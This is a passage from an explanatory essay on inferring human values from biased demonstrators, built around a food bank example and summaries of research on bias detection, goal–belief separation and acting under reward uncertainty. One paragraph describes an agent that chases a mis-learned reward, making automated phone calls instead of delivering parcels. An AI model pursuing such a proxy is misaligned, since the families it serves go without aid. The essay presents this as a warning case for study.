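Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this result depends on the observer not knowing the environment. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the two types apart, so the food bank could address the problem by recording what happened on each visit.

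### Staging failures

In the model, a volunteer with confirmation bias sometimes counts a failed visit to a street as a success, and she does so more often the more confident she is that the street is good. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may then stay on an inferior street forever if her initial opinion of the others is low enough. In one simulation, the best option succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but 1,824 of 4,000 biased people got stuck on one that succeeded half the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased people had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

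An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. Suppose two volunteers judge a street as if they had seen five good visits there and one bad one, so they expect 83 per cent (5/6) of visits to succeed. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased volunteer expects 23 per cent (5/22) to succeed and goes elsewhere, while one who counts every failure as a success expects 95 per cent (21/22) and keeps going back.

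In one version of the test, the observer also makes the person choose that option. This version took 16 rounds to tell the two types apart with 95 per cent accuracy, far fewer than the 260 that the theorem guarantees will be enough. In a gentler version, the observer spoils the option only when the person picks it. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased people experienced an average of 9.6 staged failures instead of 16.1.

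The bias in these tests was extreme. Someone who expected 83 per cent of visits to succeed would notice only about three failures in 10,000. With a weaker bias, where the same person would at first notice about one failure in nine, the forced version reached the target in 24 rounds, but the gentler version had still not reached it after 600.

Detecting the bias also requires a good rule for turning a model's scores into verdicts. When Qwen3-4B saw the choices and a log of the forced failures, its scores ranked a biased person above an unbiased one up to 92 per cent of the time, but its yes-or-no verdicts reached only about 68 per cent accuracy.

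Staging failures does not always reveal a fixed distortion. Suppose a volunteer overlooks a quarter of successful visits but always recognises a failure. She and the unbiased volunteer in the matching town both recognise staged failures, so they respond identically however many the observer stages. If she sometimes mistakes failures for successes, the two respond differently, but the paper doesn't establish which interventions would reliably identify her. It also leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

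Staging failures means deceiving the person, and at a food bank it would harm other people too. Sixteen spoiled visits could leave 16 families without a parcel. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend using verifiable counter-evidence with people who have consented, in low-stakes settings. The food bank could show the volunteer accurate records of visits that really failed and see whether she changes her route. But she might keep to it because she knows something the records omit, and calling this bias would be over-correcting. She might also change it out of annoyance or fatigue. Biechy and colleagues did not test human users, so they have no evidence on how often either would happen.

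### Separating goals from beliefs

People's judgements of an unfinished task depend on what they expect to happen next. Suppose the volunteer wants as many parcels delivered as possible, and compares two unfinished delivery rounds. In one, the driver has delivered one parcel and reached a bridge. In the other, he has delivered two and run out of time. She prefers the first because she doesn't know the bridge is closed and thinks he can deliver three more parcels across it.

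Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three ways of interpreting such a choice. The most common counts only the reward earned so far, so the learner would have to conclude that she likes bridges. Another judges each step by how far it falls short of the best available step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that this model described human comparisons better and tended to produce better policies. But it relies on the person's beliefs being correct, so a learner that knew the bridge was closed could still infer a spurious reward for reaching it. Marklund and Van Roy prefer

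score = reward so far + what the person expects from the final situation onwards

The learner estimates both the reward and the volunteer's forecast from the comparisons. The two rounds score 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 0 = 2, which explains the volunteer's choice. The agent then pursues the reward and ignores her forecast.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward found this way matches the person's long-run goals. The proof assumes that some reward function can express those goals, and that the person expects the effects of any partial course of action to wear off eventually. In their simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, more than any volunteer is likely to answer, to bring the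 typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparing courses of action that end in the same situation speeds up learning, because the demonstrator's forecasts of what happens next cancel out. If two delivery rounds both end at the bridge, one with one parcel delivered and the other with two, she will choose the second whatever she thinks about the bridge. These comparisons do not remove the pull of the desk, though, because that pull does not come from a forecast.

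*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a simple example to show that small errors in separating means from ends can have serious effects. Suppose volunteers phone households before delivering parcels, and the learner gives 0.01 points for each call and one point for each parcel. An agent that can either deliver eight parcels a day or make 1,000 automated calls will stop delivering, because the calls earn ten points and the parcels only eight.

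### Choosing whom to ask, and about what

The most reliable volunteer isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, describe a learner that knows everyone's rationality coefficient β. Before each question, it works out whose answer would leave it with the smallest expected error. Suppose one volunteer has a β of 4 and another a β of 1:

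| How much better option A is than option B | Wrong answers in 100 with β at 4 | Wrong answers in 100 with β at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | 27 |
| 3 units | 0 | 5 |

A learner that doesn't know which option is better should ask the first volunteer, who rarely gets it wrong. Once it knows that option A is better, the second volunteer is more useful, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much better A is.

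Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 people whose reliability (β) ranged from 0 to 4. Their learner questioned the more reliable people first and the less reliable ones later. Over 100 questions, it clearly outperformed learners that always asked the most reliable person or chose someone at random. But the method assumes that everyone shares one reward and that nobody has a systematic bias.

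The learner can also choose which feature to ask about. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a person considers a feature unimportant or has not noticed it. If the volunteer's choices show no consistent pattern for households with infants, she may think infants make no difference, or she may not have read that line of the form. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem by giving each feature its own β and looking for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. The learner then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations.

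In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature led to new demonstrations that improved the robot's performance by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance reduced it by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's attempt first reduced it by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers had told participants that all the features mattered, so the study doesn't show whether the method would recognise someone who really was indifferent to one.

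### Demonstrators with planted flaws

The food bank can also test its learning method on simulated volunteers whose true reward it knows. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes such simulated teachers, who may choose partly at random, give more weight to recent moments, skip a question when both options are poor, or sometimes give the opposite answer. A simulated volunteer whose judgement is still improving would be another useful test. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues find that some algorithms have guarantees for such people, but that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

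The food bank should test the learner on simulated volunteers whose values and flaws are both known. One volunteer could value only need but be distracted in a way that adds three points for presence at the desk. Another could value that presence at three points. Their ordinary choices would be the same, so the learner also needs records from the training exercise, where only the distracted volunteer would still favour the desk. A good learner should remove the three points for the first volunteer and keep them for the second. The food bank needs to test both, because a learner that always removed the points would pass a test on the first volunteer alone.

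Some demonstrators make choices that don't fit any single reward. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an agent with three rankings of outcomes. It takes an option that beats the others on at least two rankings, and otherwise picks at random. Suppose it ranks households, from best to worst, as A, B, C on the first ranking, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Offered two at a time, the agent always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A learner can't represent these choices with one score per household, but it can still meet a minimal standard. It should not bring about an outcome when it could bring about another that is higher on all three rankings.

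Passing these tests shows only that a method can handle the flaws someone thought to plant.

### From symptoms to tests

When an agent's allocations look wrong, several causes may be possible. A good next test gives different results depending on the cause.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Aid follows visibility, such as presence at the desk or a photograph on file | A copied distraction, a real value, or greater need among visible families | Swap who is visible and keep the forms the same, then check need with home visits |
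| Friends win most ties | Copied favouritism, or an automatic ranking that treated it as skill | Relabel the friend as a stranger |
| The agent shuns friends | Rankings without an example of going too far, or a one-sided filter on the records | Make the friend one point needier |
| One village gets few parcels | Few records from there, or volunteers who dislike the drive | Give the same form an address in town, and measure accuracy for the village separately |
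| Choices about infants show no pattern | Indifference or inattention | Name the feature and ask for new choices |
| The agent phones families but delivers little | A means treated as an end | Compare days that end in the same situation, with and without the calls |
| Advice changes when the question does | A preference for inaction or for the word "no" | Reverse the question and use neutral labels |
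| Predictions are accurate but plans are bad | A reward for something that merely accompanies good conduct | Compare the learned reward of the agent's plan with that of a good plan |

If the agent gives more parcels to visible families, for example, swapping which families are visible shows whether visibility itself affects the agent. If the parcels stay with the same forms after the swap, the families who were visible before may have been needier. If the parcels move to the families who are now visible, the agent's reward gives weight to presence, and the food bank still has to decide whether presence should count.

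### Acting while doubt remains

Testing rarely narrows the possibilities to a single reward. For example, the records of two volunteers and the declared bounds on their errors were consistent with any weight of presence between 0 and 2.5 points. The parcels still have to be allocated despite this uncertainty.

The agent could act only where all the surviving rewards agree, which extends orthonormal's standard from three rankings to a set of rewards. When the absent household is at least three points needier than the one at the desk, it comes first under every weight in the range. When the gap is one or two points, the choice depends on the weight. Suppose the gap in 100 such pairings is one point in 40, two points in 30, three in 20 and four in 10. The agent would settle 30 pairings and leave 70 open, which is a serious drawback if the parcels sit in a storeroom in the meantime.

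Rewards that agree can also all be wrong, for instance if none of them accounts for illness. If the food bank had not ruled out any rewards, the set would contain opposite rewards and the agent would never act.

An agent that can't wait could average over the surviving rewards instead. Suppose every weight from 0 to 2.5 is equally likely, and the agent must choose between an absent household with need 7 and one at the desk with need 5. Choosing the absent household loses 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.8 for choosing the one at the desk. But those probabilities are hard to justify. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) develops methods for acting well on average across possible rewards, but finds that the most popular way of assigning probabilities to them is biased.

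The agent can also stay close to what the demonstrators did. Suppose the food bank lets the agent's rate of choosing a household differ from the volunteer's by at most 20 percentage points. When a household with need 5 is at the desk, she gives 25 of 100 parcels to an absent household with need 7, so the agent can give it at most 45. If being at the desk should not matter, at least 55 parcels still go to the wrong household. If the volunteer was right to favour the household at the desk, the limit keeps the agent from misdirecting more than 20 additional parcels. The limit therefore does the most harm where the demonstrators were furthest from the right answer. This approach also offers little guidance in a flood or another new situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that imitation works well when data are plentiful and new cases resemble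 old ones.

The agent can also refer doubtful cases to people, but at five minutes each, the 70 open pairings would take them nearly six hours. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses an agent that asks questions when unsure. In that analysis, each well-chosen yes-or-no question at least halves the probability of a wrong action, so three questions would cut it from 50 per cent to about 6. But the analysis assumes that people answer truthfully and without mistakes. If they answer wrongly one time in ten, all three answers will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

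People may not have an answer ready, either. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that users partly construct their preferences during the conversation. The answer also depends on who is asked. If the agent asks the volunteer on duty to choose between a 7 outside and a 5 at the desk, she will still give 75 parcels out of 100 to the household in front of her.
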